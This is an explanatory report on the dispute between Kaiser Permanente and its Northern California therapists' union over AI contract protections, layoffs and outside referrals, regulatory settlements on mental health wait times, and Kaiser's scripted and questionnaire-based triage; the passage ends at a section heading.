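**Introducing AI without the union's agreement.** The therapists would have no veto under either the old contract or the one Kaiser proposes. Under the old contract, the committees could advise against the chatbot, and Kaiser could go ahead after considering their advice. The union could also file a charge with the NLRB, the federal labor agency, alleging that Kaiser had changed working conditions without bargaining. Kaiser's proposals on technology and the model of care would make that charge much harder to win. The joint AI committee Kaiser has offered could only make recommendations about the chatbot.

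If the union lost on all these points, the no-strike clause would generally prevent the therapists from striking over the chatbot until the contract expired. They could still complain to state regulators, as the union did about triage.

Patients would have fewer options under either contract because they are not parties to it. A patient who wanted a therapist instead of the chatbot could not file a grievance and would have to rely on state law and Kaiser's own complaint process.

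## Would a joint AI committee protect therapists as well as a promise in the contract?

A joint committee would probably protect therapists less than a promise in the contract, though the promise is weaker than it sounds. The wording the union wants from its Southern California contract states what technology is for, and therapists might struggle to enforce it if Kaiser cut their jobs. Kaiser's committee could give therapists earlier notice of new software but no power to stop it. Other Kaiser workers already have a similar committee, but they also have a separate agreement that protects them from layoffs.

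### The Southern California clause

The clause is Article 29 of NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), which applies to AI as well as other new technology. Its main terms are:

- Both sides acknowledge that new technology is "not intended to replace, but to assist" the employees the union represents.
- New technology should support clinical decisions and let employees concentrate on work such as assessing each patient individually.
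- It will not put any employee's license in jeopardy.
- Kaiser must notify the union before it introduces or modifies technology in a way that materially affects working conditions and practice. If the union asks, Kaiser must also involve a joint committee to ensure that the technology fits these principles.

The joint committee for behavioral health has four managers and four employees chosen by the union. It meets twice a quarter for two hours and makes recommendations, but it cannot take away any right Kaiser has under the contract. So the southern therapists have both a promise and an advisory committee, and the northern therapists could have both too.

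The southern contract followed a 196-day strike by nearly 2,400 workers. According to NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025), the main issues were wages, pensions and time for work outside appointments. Negotiations sped up in the last two weeks, after eight workers held a five-day hunger strike. The mediators were Mark Ghaly, a former state health secretary, and Darrell Steinberg, who had also mediated the 2022 northern strike. With a day of voting left, members had approved the contract by 1,799 votes to 24.

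The union's announcement did not mention the technology clause. The strike may have put pressure on Kaiser to accept it, but the clause was probably not one of the harder points to settle.

### Could an arbitrator enforce it?

An arbitrator could at least hear a dispute about the clause. The southern contract, like the northern one, has a grievance procedure that ends in binding arbitration. It excludes a few matters, such as a manager's judgment about whether Kaiser can retrain a therapist for another job, but Article 29 has no such exclusion.

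Winning would be harder because the key sentence has Kaiser acknowledge a purpose, but not promise to keep any particular number of therapists. By contrast, the southern and northern contracts flatly forbid Kaiser to displace employees with volunteers. The negotiators could have written the same ban for software, and an arbitrator, who cannot add terms to the contract, might conclude that they chose not to.

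If Kaiser introduced a program that did part of the therapists' work and then cut jobs, the union would need evidence of Kaiser's purpose, such as an internal plan that justified the program by the salaries it would save. Kaiser could reply that it had bought the program to shorten waits and that the job cuts were a side effect.

The duty to notify the union would be easier to enforce, because the arbitrator would only have to find out whether Kaiser had given notice. But the remedy might only be an order to notify and consult the union, which would not give anyone their job back.

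The clause would still give the northern therapists an argument they now lack, because their old contract has no article on technology. An arbitrator could also use the statement of purpose to interpret less clear parts of the contract.

### What else is in the southern contract

Two of the "Terrible Three" proposals closely resemble terms the union's southern members already have. Article 11 of their contract gives Kaiser "sole discretion" over its models of care, in almost the same words as the northern proposal.

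The same article lets Kaiser refer patients to outside providers when it has no appointments within the legal time limits. Kaiser may also do so when, in its own judgment, a referral would improve access or care, or meet members' expectations. If the use of outside providers eliminates therapists' jobs, Kaiser has to:

- give the union and the affected employees 60 days' notice
- prefer those employees over outside applicants for certain open jobs, and train them if this is reasonably possible
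- offer people it lays off three months' pay and benefits, on condition that they sign an agreement giving up legal claims against Kaiser.

The severance in the northern proposal may be similar, since so much of the other wording is.

In an appendix, the union also agreed not to take any action intended to "undermine" Kaiser's efforts to change its models of care. If the union believes patients may be at risk, it has to tell Kaiser first, and it can go to public authorities only if Kaiser does not address the problem. A similar promise in the north could make it harder for the union to run another campaign like the one before the San Francisco supervisors.

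These terms weaken the promise on technology. In the hypothetical case of the chatbot for mild anxiety, the union could cite Article 29 under the southern contract, but Kaiser could cite Article 11, which deals directly with outside referrals and the layoffs that follow. Arbitrators often give a specific clause more weight than a general one, so the therapists might get only their notice and severance.

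### Kaiser's agreement with the Alliance

Kaiser prefers to point to its agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other workers. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides negotiated it. Seventeen representatives from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time.

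The text, published as UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025) by a nurses' union that belongs to the Alliance, relies on two kinds of body:

- **A national task force.** Five union and five management members discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regions. They can recommend how to develop it, introduce it and train people to use it.
- **Unit-based teams.** Kaiser has more than 3,500 of these teams, in which frontline workers and managers from one department meet regularly. The agreement encourages them to find problems that technology might solve and to pass their ideas on.

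Kaiser agreed to take workers' input into account at stages that "may include" identifying a problem, designing a solution, introducing it, training staff and evaluating the result. The negotiators disagreed most about when this should start. The unions wanted a say from the moment somebody defined the problem. Managers sometimes said the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, when Kaiser would already have chosen a product. One manager warned that a commitment to involve workers "at inception" could lead to many grievances, because it is hard to say when an idea begins. The final text provides for "early engagement" through the task force but sets no deadline.

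The unions also asked repeatedly for an inventory of the AI tools Kaiser already uses, and managers replied that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to Kaiser's regions and units buying technology separately. A committee will find it hard to advise on software it does not know about.

The unions had suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees instead. Managers objected that these committees deal with confidential and financial matters and need technical expertise.

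The AI agreement adds no job protections. It refers to older agreements, including the Employment and Income Security Agreement, which protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or introduces new technology. Kochan and colleagues think the negotiators said little about job security because they already had these protections. The unions also kept their local right to bargain over the effects of new technology, since the agreement provides that task force discussions do not replace such bargaining.

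### Does the Alliance agreement work?

In August, Kaiser Permanente told its northern therapists that the MIT Sloan School of Management had recognized the deal as a "landmark agreement". The phrase comes from the executive summary of the report by Kochan and colleagues, who praise the agreement throughout. But Kaiser left out their finding that the agreement's statement of shared values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

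The report's listed funders are the Worker Empowerment Research Fund, the Omidyar Network and two MIT bodies, not Kaiser. But the researchers were close to the people they studied. Thomas Kochan has followed Kaiser's partnership with its unions since 1997. Before the negotiations, he presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in technology decisions, and the agreement draws on it. Kaiser and the Alliance also had the right to review a draft and suggest changes.

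The researchers mainly watched the negotiations and took notes, and they talked informally with union and management participants instead of interviewing them formally. They attended the unions' private meetings but none of management's. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the negotiators argued, but weaker evidence of why Kaiser agreed.

The agreement is also too recent to be evidence of results. It gives Kaiser and the Alliance 120 days after ratification to set up the task force. UNAC/UHCP's members ratified their contracts on March 20, 2026, and Kaiser Permanente (2026) reported that Alliance members had ratified 52 contracts by April 16. The deadline therefore fell between mid-July and mid-August, depending on which ratification counts.

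In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the database in which unit-based teams record their projects. This shows that Kaiser has begun to carry out part of the agreement, but not that workers have changed a decision about AI or that anyone has kept a job because of it.

The wider partnership is also in trouble. After settling the AI terms, the unions went on strike over pay, and in February 2026 Kaiser ended national bargaining and dealt with each local union separately. The AI agreement survived as an addendum to the local contracts. Kochan and colleagues hope working on it will help the two sides rebuild trust, but the task force will depend on some of the cooperation that broke down.

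### The committee offered to the NUHW

Kaiser Permanente told therapists in June that the committee it had offered them was "comparable" to those it had negotiated with its partnership unions. That seems to describe the committee's role fairly. Managers, clinicians and union representatives would sit on it and offer input and recommendations on AI in mental health care.

Kaiser's messages do not include the text of the proposal, so it is unclear whether the union would have half the seats, as the Alliance does, or whether Kaiser would have to tell the committee about software before buying it or only before introducing it. It is also unclear whether the executives who choose Kaiser's technology would attend. Few of them took part in the Alliance negotiations, and Kochan and colleagues advise Kaiser to put them on the task force.

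The bigger difference is that Alliance members already have other protections in their contract besides an advisory body. Kaiser has mentioned no job protection to go with the therapists' committee, and it is seeking more freedom to lay therapists off. If Kaiser also won its technology proposal, it could ignore the committee's advice, perhaps without having to bargain over the effects.

The committee could still be useful. Therapists could point out faults in a program before Kaiser had trained thousands of people to use it, and the union would learn about some plans sooner. Kaiser may have less reason to ignore advice about bad software than advice about lost jobs.

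### Why has each side refused the other's safeguard?

Kaiser complained that the union rejected the committee "outright without engaging on its substance". The union's reasons are less well documented. The NUHW probably turned the committee down because it had asked for safeguards as well as collaboration, and the committee would provide only some collaboration. The union may also have worried that accepting a committee would make it easier for Kaiser to refuse the clause.

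That does not fully explain why it made no counterproposal. It could have asked for a committee with equal membership, advance notice of new tools and the southern wording on replacement, each of which Kaiser has already accepted in at least one contract.

Kaiser says it is refusing the clause because it needs to be able to adapt as technology changes. But in its June and August messages, Kaiser did not explain why wording it had accepted in Los Angeles and San Diego would not work in Oakland.

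A Kaiser spokesperson gave a broader defense in Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, saying "AI automates tasks, not jobs". If that is right, a promise not to replace therapists would barely restrict Kaiser. But an employer that automates enough tasks may need fewer people, and Kaiser may not want an arbitrator to decide when AI has gone from assisting therapists to replacing them.

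Kaiser could also be holding back the promise to trade it for control over the model of care and outside referrals, which it already has in the south. If so, the northern contract may end up much like the southern one, and the union would have to decide whether the promise was worth accepting two of the proposals it has campaigned against.

### What Kaiser's nurses sought and won

Nurses in the Alliance have already settled. UNAC/UHCP (2026), which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, listed three gains on AI: a voice in technology decisions, a joint task force with equal representation, and a commitment to ethical and transparent use. The union's contracts run through September 2029 (UNAC/UHCP, *We Have Ratified Our Kaiser Contracts*, 2026). Its members went on strike for four weeks early in 2026, but negotiators had agreed on the AI terms in August 2025,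 so the strike did not win those terms, although it may have helped to win the contracts that contain them.

The California Nurses Association was still negotiating when San Francisco voted. Some of its concerns are about AI that Kaiser already uses. In July, *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse* (Johnson, 2026) reported complaints from nurses who answer advice and triage calls.

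The Alliance agreement would give such nurses only limited protection against surveillance. Kaiser must tell the union, in line with local practice, about any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance. A nurse who objected to the monitoring would have to find a provision in her local contract that forbids it.

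## Does Kaiser's record suggest that it would cut staff or send more patients elsewhere?

Kaiser's record gives good reason to expect that it would send more patients to outside therapists, because it has greatly expanded its outside network since 2022. There is weaker evidence that it would lay off its own therapists. Kaiser has been hiring in Northern California and says it has never laid off mental health clinicians there. But it did much of that hiring while regulators were pressing it to shorten waits, and some of that pressure is due to end before a new contract would expire.

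### The state settlement of 2023

California's regulator, the DMHC, has been finding faults in Kaiser's mental health care since 2012. Its director, Mary Watanabe, described the history to a state Assembly committee in May 2025, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2025). A 2012 inspection led to a $4 million fine. In 2015 the DMHC found that Kaiser had not corrected some of the problems, and in 2017 Kaiser agreed to three years of improvements. Complaints about its behavioral health care rose 20 percent in 2021. The DMHC began a special inspection in May 2022, and that August it opened an investigation into how Kaiser was treating patients during the therapists' strike.

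Kaiser settled both cases in October 2023. The union calls this a $200 million settlement, but only a quarter of the money is a fine. As DMHC (2023) announced, there are two parts:

- a fine of $50 million, the largest the agency had ever imposed on a health plan
- a pledge by Kaiser to spend $150 million over five years on behavioral health programs for Californians in general.

Watanabe told the committee that Kaiser had paid $40 million of the fine and would owe the other $10 million only if it failed to meet the terms. She also said the $150 million was not meant for fixing Kaiser's own problems.

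The DMHC found that Kaiser had often failed to offer appointments on time, had supervised its medical groups poorly, and had not sent patients out of network when its own providers were unavailable. According to the settlement, as quoted in NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Settlement*, a "lack of clinical staff" led to "excessive wait times" for individual therapy. In the second half of 2022, patients waited an average of 21.4 business days between non-urgent follow-up appointments, more than twice the legal limit of ten. The strike lasted for ten weeks of that period and probably raised the average.

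Kaiser acknowledged in its *Corrective Action Work Plan* (2024), which the settlement required, that its network of clinicians had been "insufficient to meet increasing member needs", particularly after the COVID-19 pandemic.

It is harder to tell how much Kaiser has corrected since. The DMHC's special inspection found 20 deficiencies, and the agency reported on Kaiser's progress in February 2025. The union, NUHW, counted 19 deficiencies still uncorrected in *Two years after being hit with the largest mental health fine* (2025). LAist's *As the Kaiser strike drags on, state regulators say the company hasn’t* also reported that deficiencies remained. But the DMHC had accepted Kaiser's work plan only a month before its progress report, so much of the work was at an early stage.

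The union also said that Kaiser had missed its October 2025 deadline, without mentioning that the DMHC had approved an extension in April. Fernandes (2025), in *Determination re Request for Consultation Period Extension*, wrote that extending the period by a year, to October 10, 2026, complied with the settlement's terms. Kaiser still had to submit reports and meet with the agency every quarter. When the period ends, the DMHC is to carry out a follow-up inspection and can impose more penalties if it finds violations.

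### The federal settlement of 2026

In February 2026, Kaiser settled three federal investigations into its mental health coverage in California. The cases concerned employee benefit plans and a parity law that forbids such plans from restricting mental health care more tightly than medical care. The federal law on employee benefits generally doesn't cover government employers' plans, so San Francisco's employees probably gain little directly from this settlement.

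The union's figure of $31 million is accurate, but most of it is refunds. Under the US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Kaiser must repay members at least $28,323,219 for care they got outside its network and pay a penalty of $2,832,321.90, half of what the department assessed. The refunds count from July 30, 2025, a day before Kaiser began sending notices about a similar refund process under the state settlement, so some payments may satisfy both regulators.

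KQED's total of more than $231 million combines the two settlements. About $53 million of that is penalties, including the $10 million Kaiser may not have to pay.

Kaiser acknowledged that it had "at times failed" in its duty to make sure its medical groups provided timely and appropriate behavioral health care, and that it had lacked data on what the medical groups and outside providers were doing. As a result, providers may have been able to use scores from questionnaires about patients' mood, anxiety and daily functioning to decide how much care they needed. The Labor Department had made the stronger allegation that Kaiser used questionnaires to deny coverage improperly, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Kaiser Settles Mental Health Probes With Labor Department* (2026).

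Several of Kaiser's promises bear on the contract dispute:

- The clinician who treats a patient decides the level and length of care, and a questionnaire score cannot be the only basis for that decision.
- Kaiser will not assign new patients to a clinician who would then be unable to see existing patients on time.
- Kaiser will make reasonable efforts to keep an adequate network, by "recruitment of and/or contracting with" new providers as necessary.

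The promise about new patients has much the same purpose as the ratio of new to returning patients in the old union contract. Kaiser proposed to abolish that ratio six months before it signed the federal settlement. If Kaiser abolishes it, the company will need another way to protect follow-up appointments.

The promise about the network protects patients more than therapists. Kaiser can keep it by hiring therapists or by contracting with outside ones, so it could replace employees with contractors as long as patients got appropriate and timely care.

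For two years, Kaiser must send the department quarterly reports on any problems and annual reports comparing its mental health and medical networks. The annual reports cover waiting times, the number of providers per member, and complaints. If the settlement took effect in February 2026, the last quarterly report will cover the first three months of 2028.

### How many therapists has Kaiser hired?

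Two days before the March 2026 strike, Kaiser Permanente told its therapists that it had 25 percent more licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California than five years earlier. It also said it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and had "never had a reduction in force" of mental health clinicians in the region.

The number of therapists on strike supports the first claim. It rose 20 percent in under four years, from about 2,000 in 2022 to about 2,400 in 2026. If Kaiser's 25 percent figure refers to roughly the same group, Kaiser added nearly 500 clinicians.

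Kaiser also pays to train new therapists. Its Mental Health Scholars Academy covers 75 percent of tuition for employees who study for a master's degree or doctorate in mental health, and more than 270 were enrolled in the spring of 2026. Kaiser would have little reason to do this if it expected to need far fewer therapists within a few years.

Kaiser says it has invested $2 billion since 2020, but that figure is less informative. KQED reports that the money went to expand both facilities and provider networks, so it is unclear how much paid for Kaiser's own therapists.

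Kaiser's outside network has grown much faster than its staff. Its figures for the whole of California are:

- From April 2022 to April 2024, it added more than 400 clinicians to its own staff.
- By the summer of 2024, it had added nearly 8,100 mental health providers in total since 2022, according to a report on the DMHC website.
- By April 2026, the total had reached about 17,400, according to Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026).

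Kaiser says that over this period it hired "hundreds" of providers itself and added "thousands" from outside. If it hired fewer than a thousand, more than 94 percent of the new providers are contractors.

This comparison exaggerates the shift in care, because a Kaiser therapist mainly treats Kaiser members while a contractor may see only a few of them. But it shows that Kaiser turned to contractors when it needed more capacity. Mia Bonta, who chairs the Assembly's health committee, said Kaiser had told her it was trying to improve access by opening its network to contracted providers.

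### Are patients still waiting too long?

California requires health plans to offer a first non-urgent mental health appointment within ten business days of a request, and a follow-up within ten business days of the previous appointment. A qualified provider can allow a longer wait if it would not harm the patient.

Kaiser told the DMHC that it had met or exceeded the requirements for first, follow-up, urgent and non-urgent care from December 2024 to December 2025. It gave no average waits or percentages with that statement.

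The exception for longer waits makes the claim harder to interpret. After each session, Kaiser's therapists record whether a patient who needs more individual therapy should return within ten days or can safely wait longer. A month's wait may therefore count as timely care. Kaiser audits these records to check that the therapist's recommendation was followed, but a therapist with a full calendar may find it easier to record that a patient can wait.

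State investigators found that Kaiser's intake service in Northern California had split intake into two steps, according to the union's summary of the settlement. Patients had a short call within ten business days, which Kaiser counted as a first appointment within the legal time limit, and then often waited several weeks for a full assessment. Kaiser says it has since redesigned intake so that patients go through fewer steps before treatment.

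In the state's own yearly test, health plans or their contractors survey a sample of providers. A plan passes if at least 70 percent of those providers offer an appointment on time. Dan Southard, the DMHC's chief deputy director, told the Assembly committee that 2025 was the first year the agency would hold plans to this rate.

Complaints to the DMHC during two strikes are some of the best independent evidence of improvement. The DMHC received nearly 500 complaints during the ten-week northern strike of 2022, or about 50 a week, and most were about timely access. During nearly seven months of the southern strike that began in October 2024, it received 153, or between five and six a week, even though more workers were on strike. Fewer than a third of those were about timely access.

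Complaints are an imperfect measure of waits, since many patients don't know they can complain to the state. The two strikes also took place in different regions. Still, such a large difference suggests that Kaiser had become much better at finding patients appointments when its own therapists were on strike.

Patients and clinicians continued to report serious delays. At the Assembly hearing, Milton Brown, a psychologist who treats suicidal patients, said his daughter waited 11 days for therapy after she left a hospital following a suicide attempt. He said she later waited a month after an intensive outpatient program, and that Kaiser took four months to approve the specialized treatment he had asked for. About 35 other members sent the committee written accounts. These cases show that Kaiser has sometimes failed people at high risk, but not how often.

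Kaiser did not attend that hearing either. It sent a two-page letter, in which it acknowledged that it had fallen short in the past.

### Where does Kaiser send its patients?

It is unclear what share of therapy Kaiser's outside contractors provide. Kaiser has a dashboard that tracks how many first appointments it books inside and outside the organization, but it has mostly published counts of providers.

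The work plan names three of the larger companies. Grow Therapy and Little Otter work with Kaiser in Northern California and have therapists for children and couples. Rula offers individual and child therapy in Southern California. Kaiser has also signed up smaller groups that specialize in eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder and trauma.

Kaiser describes the three companies as groups of therapists and mentions no chatbots. Its network is large, so chatbots could still be used elsewhere in it, and the companies' therapists could use software themselves. Kaiser also offers emotional support through Headspace, and it is unclear whether a person or a program provides it. But the record so far consists mainly of referrals to human therapists.

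In April 2026, eight months after asking for more freedom to refer patients out, Kaiser was still developing a report on how many referred patients connect with an outside provider. Kaiser directly books more than 98 percent of outside referrals in Southern California and about 60 percent in Northern California, where the remaining patients presumably have to arrange their own appointments.

Neither settlement shows whether outside care is as good as Kaiser's own. The DMHC criticized Kaiser for failing to track what happened to patients after referral, so Kaiser itself may not have known. Kaiser says it has since at least doubled its audits of outside providers. It reports that the audits have found ways to improve documentation and that it gives providers feedback and training, but it has not published a comparison with its own therapists.

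Southard told the Assembly committee that continuity of care generally means seeing the same provider over time. The law on timely access does not guarantee this. Watanabe said that starting again with somebody new can be very hard for a patient who has been through trauma or violence. Most of the complaints during the southern strike came from members who wanted their own striking therapist rather than the replacement Kaiser offered. Layoffs would also separate patients from their therapists, but permanently.

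Outside care can also be better for a patient than Kaiser's own care. Brown wanted Kaiser to pay for dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people at risk of suicide, and argued that Kaiser's own version was watered down. He runs a clinic that provides this therapy, sometimes at Kaiser's expense, so he has a financial interest in such referrals as well as personal experience.

Regulators have pushed Kaiser to send more patients to outside providers. The state settlement requires Kaiser to improve access to those providers and bars it from refusing a referral solely because a patient's condition is severe or chronic. The outside network has therefore grown partly in response to the state, and not simply as a way to avoid hiring.

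### Would Kaiser keep its therapists under a looser contract?

Kaiser made no layoffs, which counts in its favor because the old contract did not forbid ordinary ones. After the southern strike, it also moved patients back to their usual therapists "as appropriate", even though it had relied on temporary staff and its outside network for 29 weeks.

Kaiser's behavior since 2022 is limited evidence of what it would do in 2029 with a much larger outside network and permission to cut jobs because of subcontracting. It has had too few clinicians and rising demand, so it has had little reason to lay off therapists. Two sets of regulators have also been examining its waiting times, and it had promised the union that it would hire more.

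Kaiser told the DMHC that temporary staff and outside providers had given it enough capacity to offer members timely appointments throughout the seven-month southern strike. A company that can do this depends less on its own therapists, both during a strike and when it decides how many to employ.

Kaiser could also shrink its staff without layoffs by not replacing therapists who quit or retire. It already has fewer triage clinicians at Walnut Creek. Slower hiring and more outside referrals seem more likely than mass layoffs, at least while therapists remain scarce. Watanabe said the shortage was especially clear among clinicians with a master's degree or higher, the training most of Kaiser's therapists have.

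Kaiser's record in Southern California is a better test than its record in Northern California, since the southern contract already lets Kaiser lay off therapists because of outside referrals. Kaiser's assurance that it has never had layoffs covers only Northern California, so it doesn't show whether Kaiser has used that power.

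## What automated tools does Kaiser already use in mental health care?

Kaiser uses automated tools at two points in its mental health care. New patients in Northern California answer scripted questions, by phone or online, and their answers largely determine what care Kaiser offers them. Once treatment begins, therapists can use AI to record sessions and draft their notes. Only the note-taking is clearly AI, but the scripted questions have replaced work that licensed therapists used to do.

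Most of what is known about triage at Kaiser comes from two complaints the union filed with regulators. NUHW (2025) covers the phone line, and NUHW (2026) covers the e-visit, an online questionnaire. The union attached photographs of the phone scripts and screenshots of the e-visit, so its account of the questions is more reliable than its claims about the harm they cause.

### How therapists used to do triage

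Until the end of 2023, a new patient who called for help spoke to a licensed therapist, typically for 10 to 15 minutes. In many areas, Kaiser employed "triage clinicians" just for these calls. They spent their first four weeks watching an experienced colleague and generally needed about a year to become fully competent.

The therapist took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, and made a preliminary diagnosis. The next step could be:

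- the emergency room, for a patient in crisis
- an urgent appointment within 48 hours, for a patient at risk
- a non-urgent appointment within ten business days
- a referral to an outside provider or a specialty such as addiction medicine.

A therapist could also notice a caller's tone of voice and ask questions that weren't on any list. The union argues that this matters most for children, because parents may not think to mention that a child has lost friends or stopped washing.

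### What happens when a patient calls now

Since January 2024, Kaiser has routed these calls to a call center whose operators need only a high school diploma. The union says that a call typically lasts less than three minutes. The operator asks between one and four questions, depending on the answers:

- The operator first asks adults whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, either now or in the last five days.
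- If the answer is yes, the operator transfers the call to Kaiser's Regional Triage Center, where a licensed clinician takes over.
- Otherwise, the operator asks about anxiety and depression. A patient who reports either gets further questions from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire on depression.
- The operator then books a first appointment with a therapist, or refers the patient to a Kaiser treatment program, a class or an outside company.

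Since April 2025, operators have also been able to book urgent appointments themselves.

Licensed clinicians therefore still do triage for callers who report thoughts of harm. Therapists told the union that for other callers, no clinician reviews or approves the operator's choice. Kaiser told KQED that it trains these clerical staff to transfer emergencies to clinicians. That matches the transfers the union describes, but it doesn't help a patient whose emergency the script misses.

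Kaiser still has licensed staff triage other patients. According to the 2025 complaint, a clinician assesses new patients who walk into a mental health clinic. Callers with a physical problem can speak to an advice nurse, NUHW noted in *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators to triage* (2025).

### What happens in an e-visit

Patients can also start on Kaiser's website, where the company has offered an e-visit for anxiety and depression since late 2023. They choose it from a list of symptoms. On the first page, Kaiser says the e-visit is only for non-urgent concerns. Kaiser tells patients to call 911 or go to the nearest hospital in an emergency, and to call their local clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms.

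Patients who continue answer up to fifteen questions about the past two weeks. Eight come from the PHQ-9 and seven from the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire on anxiety. For each problem, such as poor sleep or constant worry, the patient chooses one of four answers, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points). The total indicates severity. On the PHQ-9, 9 points usually count as mild depression and 10 as moderate.

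Kaiser left out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm. An eight-item version without that question is common, partly for settings where nobody is available to respond to a worrying answer. But without the question, Kaiser relies on suicidal patients to read the first page and call.

The union collected the results of four e-visits between April 23 and June 8, 2026, each with answers at a different level of severity:

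| Depression score | Anxiety score | What Kaiser offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | Stress management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
| 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
| 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another outside company, or therapy with Kaiser |

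The person with minimal symptoms saw only the first four questions. The union's claim that Kaiser denied this person therapy is too strong, because the results page also suggested contacting the clinic.

The scores of 24 and 21 are the highest possible, so that person must have answered "nearly every day" to all fifteen questions. Kaiser offered a choice of therapists but, according to the complaint, didn't indicate how soon the first appointment would be. A triage clinician would have asked whether the patient was safe in the meantime.

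The e-visit results for mild and moderate symptoms matter most for the contract dispute because they direct patients away from Kaiser's staff, and the layoff proposal would let Kaiser cut jobs as a result of such referrals. Kaiser referred these patients to an outside company and offered no appointment with its own therapists. It described the company's service as therapy "with a mental health therapist", so the results are not evidence that Kaiser sends patients to chatbots.

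Four e-visits are enough to show that Kaiser's recommendations vary with the scores, but not how many patients get each recommendation or how often it is wrong.

### Does a clinician review the answers?

According to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Simple online e-visits growing in use among Kaiser Permanente patients*, a health care professional reviews the patient's answers in an e-visit, and the patient receives a reply within four hours, usually sooner. Timestamps on the union's screenshots show recommendations arriving within seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the answers.

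Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different e-visits. Kaiser offers e-visits for about 30 health concerns, and the study that prompted Kaiser's description covered urinary tract infections, allergies, acne and travel advice. An e-visit for one of those may lead to a prescription, which a professional has to approve, while the reply about anxiety or depression is mostly links for booking care.

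Kaiser adds the answers to the patient's medical record, so a therapist can read them at the first appointment, after the patient has seen the recommendation. But a patient who decides to try a self-care app might never have an appointment.

Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland said clinical decisions "remain with licensed healthcare professionals" but gave no more details about the technology, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

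### Who may do triage in California?

The main state rule is section 1367.03 of the Health and Safety Code, which the California Legislature's *SB225* (2021) amended. It defines triage as assessing a patient's concerns and symptoms, through communication with a physician, registered nurse or other qualified health professional, to determine how urgently the patient needs care. The professional must be trained in triage. Health plans must offer this service by telephone around the clock, and patients should not wait more than 30 minutes to speak to the professional.

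Unlicensed staff may ask a patient questions on behalf of licensed staff in order to refer the patient to them. But unlicensed staff may not, "under any circumstances", use the answers to assess or advise the patient, or to determine when the patient needs to see a licensed professional.

Other health plans interpret the rule much as the union does. HPSJ covers people on Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people with low incomes. Its *Provider Education* notice tells providers that only licensed personnel may triage these patients.

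Kaiser's phone system is hard to reconcile with the rule. The rule clearly allows transferring a suicidal caller to a licensed clinician. But an operator who books another caller for an appointment in ten days because the caller answered "no" seems to be using that answer to determine when the patient needs to be seen. Kaiser could argue that its operators decide nothing and only follow a script, but the rule has no exception for scripts, and following one does not make an operator a qualified health professional.

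The e-visit is a less clear case. The restriction on unlicensed staff applies to people who handle calls, and the e-visit has no staff. The section also requires triage by telephone but doesn't say that every online route to an appointment must include it. This makes Kaiser's main defense relevant. Kaiser says the e-visit is only an additional path and that patients can reach a live person by calling the number on the screen.

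But a "live person" may not be a qualified health professional. If the number leads to the same operators, a patient who doesn't know how urgent the problem is might not reach a clinician by either route. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Timely Access to Care* says patients can call at any hour and speak to a qualified professional to decide whether a problem is urgent. The legality of the e-visit may therefore depend partly on whether such a professional answers the phone.

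### The complaint of July 20, 2026

The union sent its complaint about the e-visit to the state regulator (the DMHC) and the US Department of Labor. It alleges that Kaiser uses an algorithm to triage patients and decide whether they need therapy, fails to screen them for suicide risk, and in effect practices psychology and social work without a license. It also repeats the 2025 complaint about phone operators. The union wants both agencies to order Kaiser to stop and to penalize it more heavily because of its earlier settlements.

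The DMHC confirmed that it is investigating and told CalMatters that the details are confidential. It also said that no union had previously complained to it about a health plan's alleged use of algorithms and AI in behavioral health care. Neither CalMatters nor *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reported a response from the Labor Department.

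An investigation does not establish that Kaiser did anything wrong. The DMHC had received the complaint about phone operators a year earlier, and the union described those practices as "still unaddressed". In an earlier article, NUHW acknowledged that state authorities had not directly cited Kaiser for using clerical workers and algorithms in triage, but argued that the practice was plainly illegal.

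The union overstates the state's position on suicide screening when it says the DMHC cited Kaiser for "this precise violation" in February 2025. In the passage the union quotes, the DMHC criticizes Kaiser's oversight of suicide screening and treatment in general and does not mention the e-visit. The finding still gives the DMHC a reason to ask why Kaiser dropped the question about self-harm.

The Labor Department also has a reason to take an interest, because Kaiser promised in the February 2026 settlement that it would not decide a patient's level of care solely on a questionnaire score. The union's e-visits took place two to four months later, and Kaiser appears to have based what it offered only on the answers. Kaiser could reply that its promise concerns decisions by a patient's treating clinician, and that an e-visit patient doesn't have one yet.

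In 2024 the union made a similar complaint about automated reviews of whether patients at Rula, one of Kaiser's outside companies, still needed therapy. Kaiser said in the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare* (2024) that self-assessment tools may help to gather information from patients "but are never the only factor". That may be true of patients already in therapy, but it is harder to see what other factor there was in the four e-visits.

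### Can a questionnaire do triage without AI?

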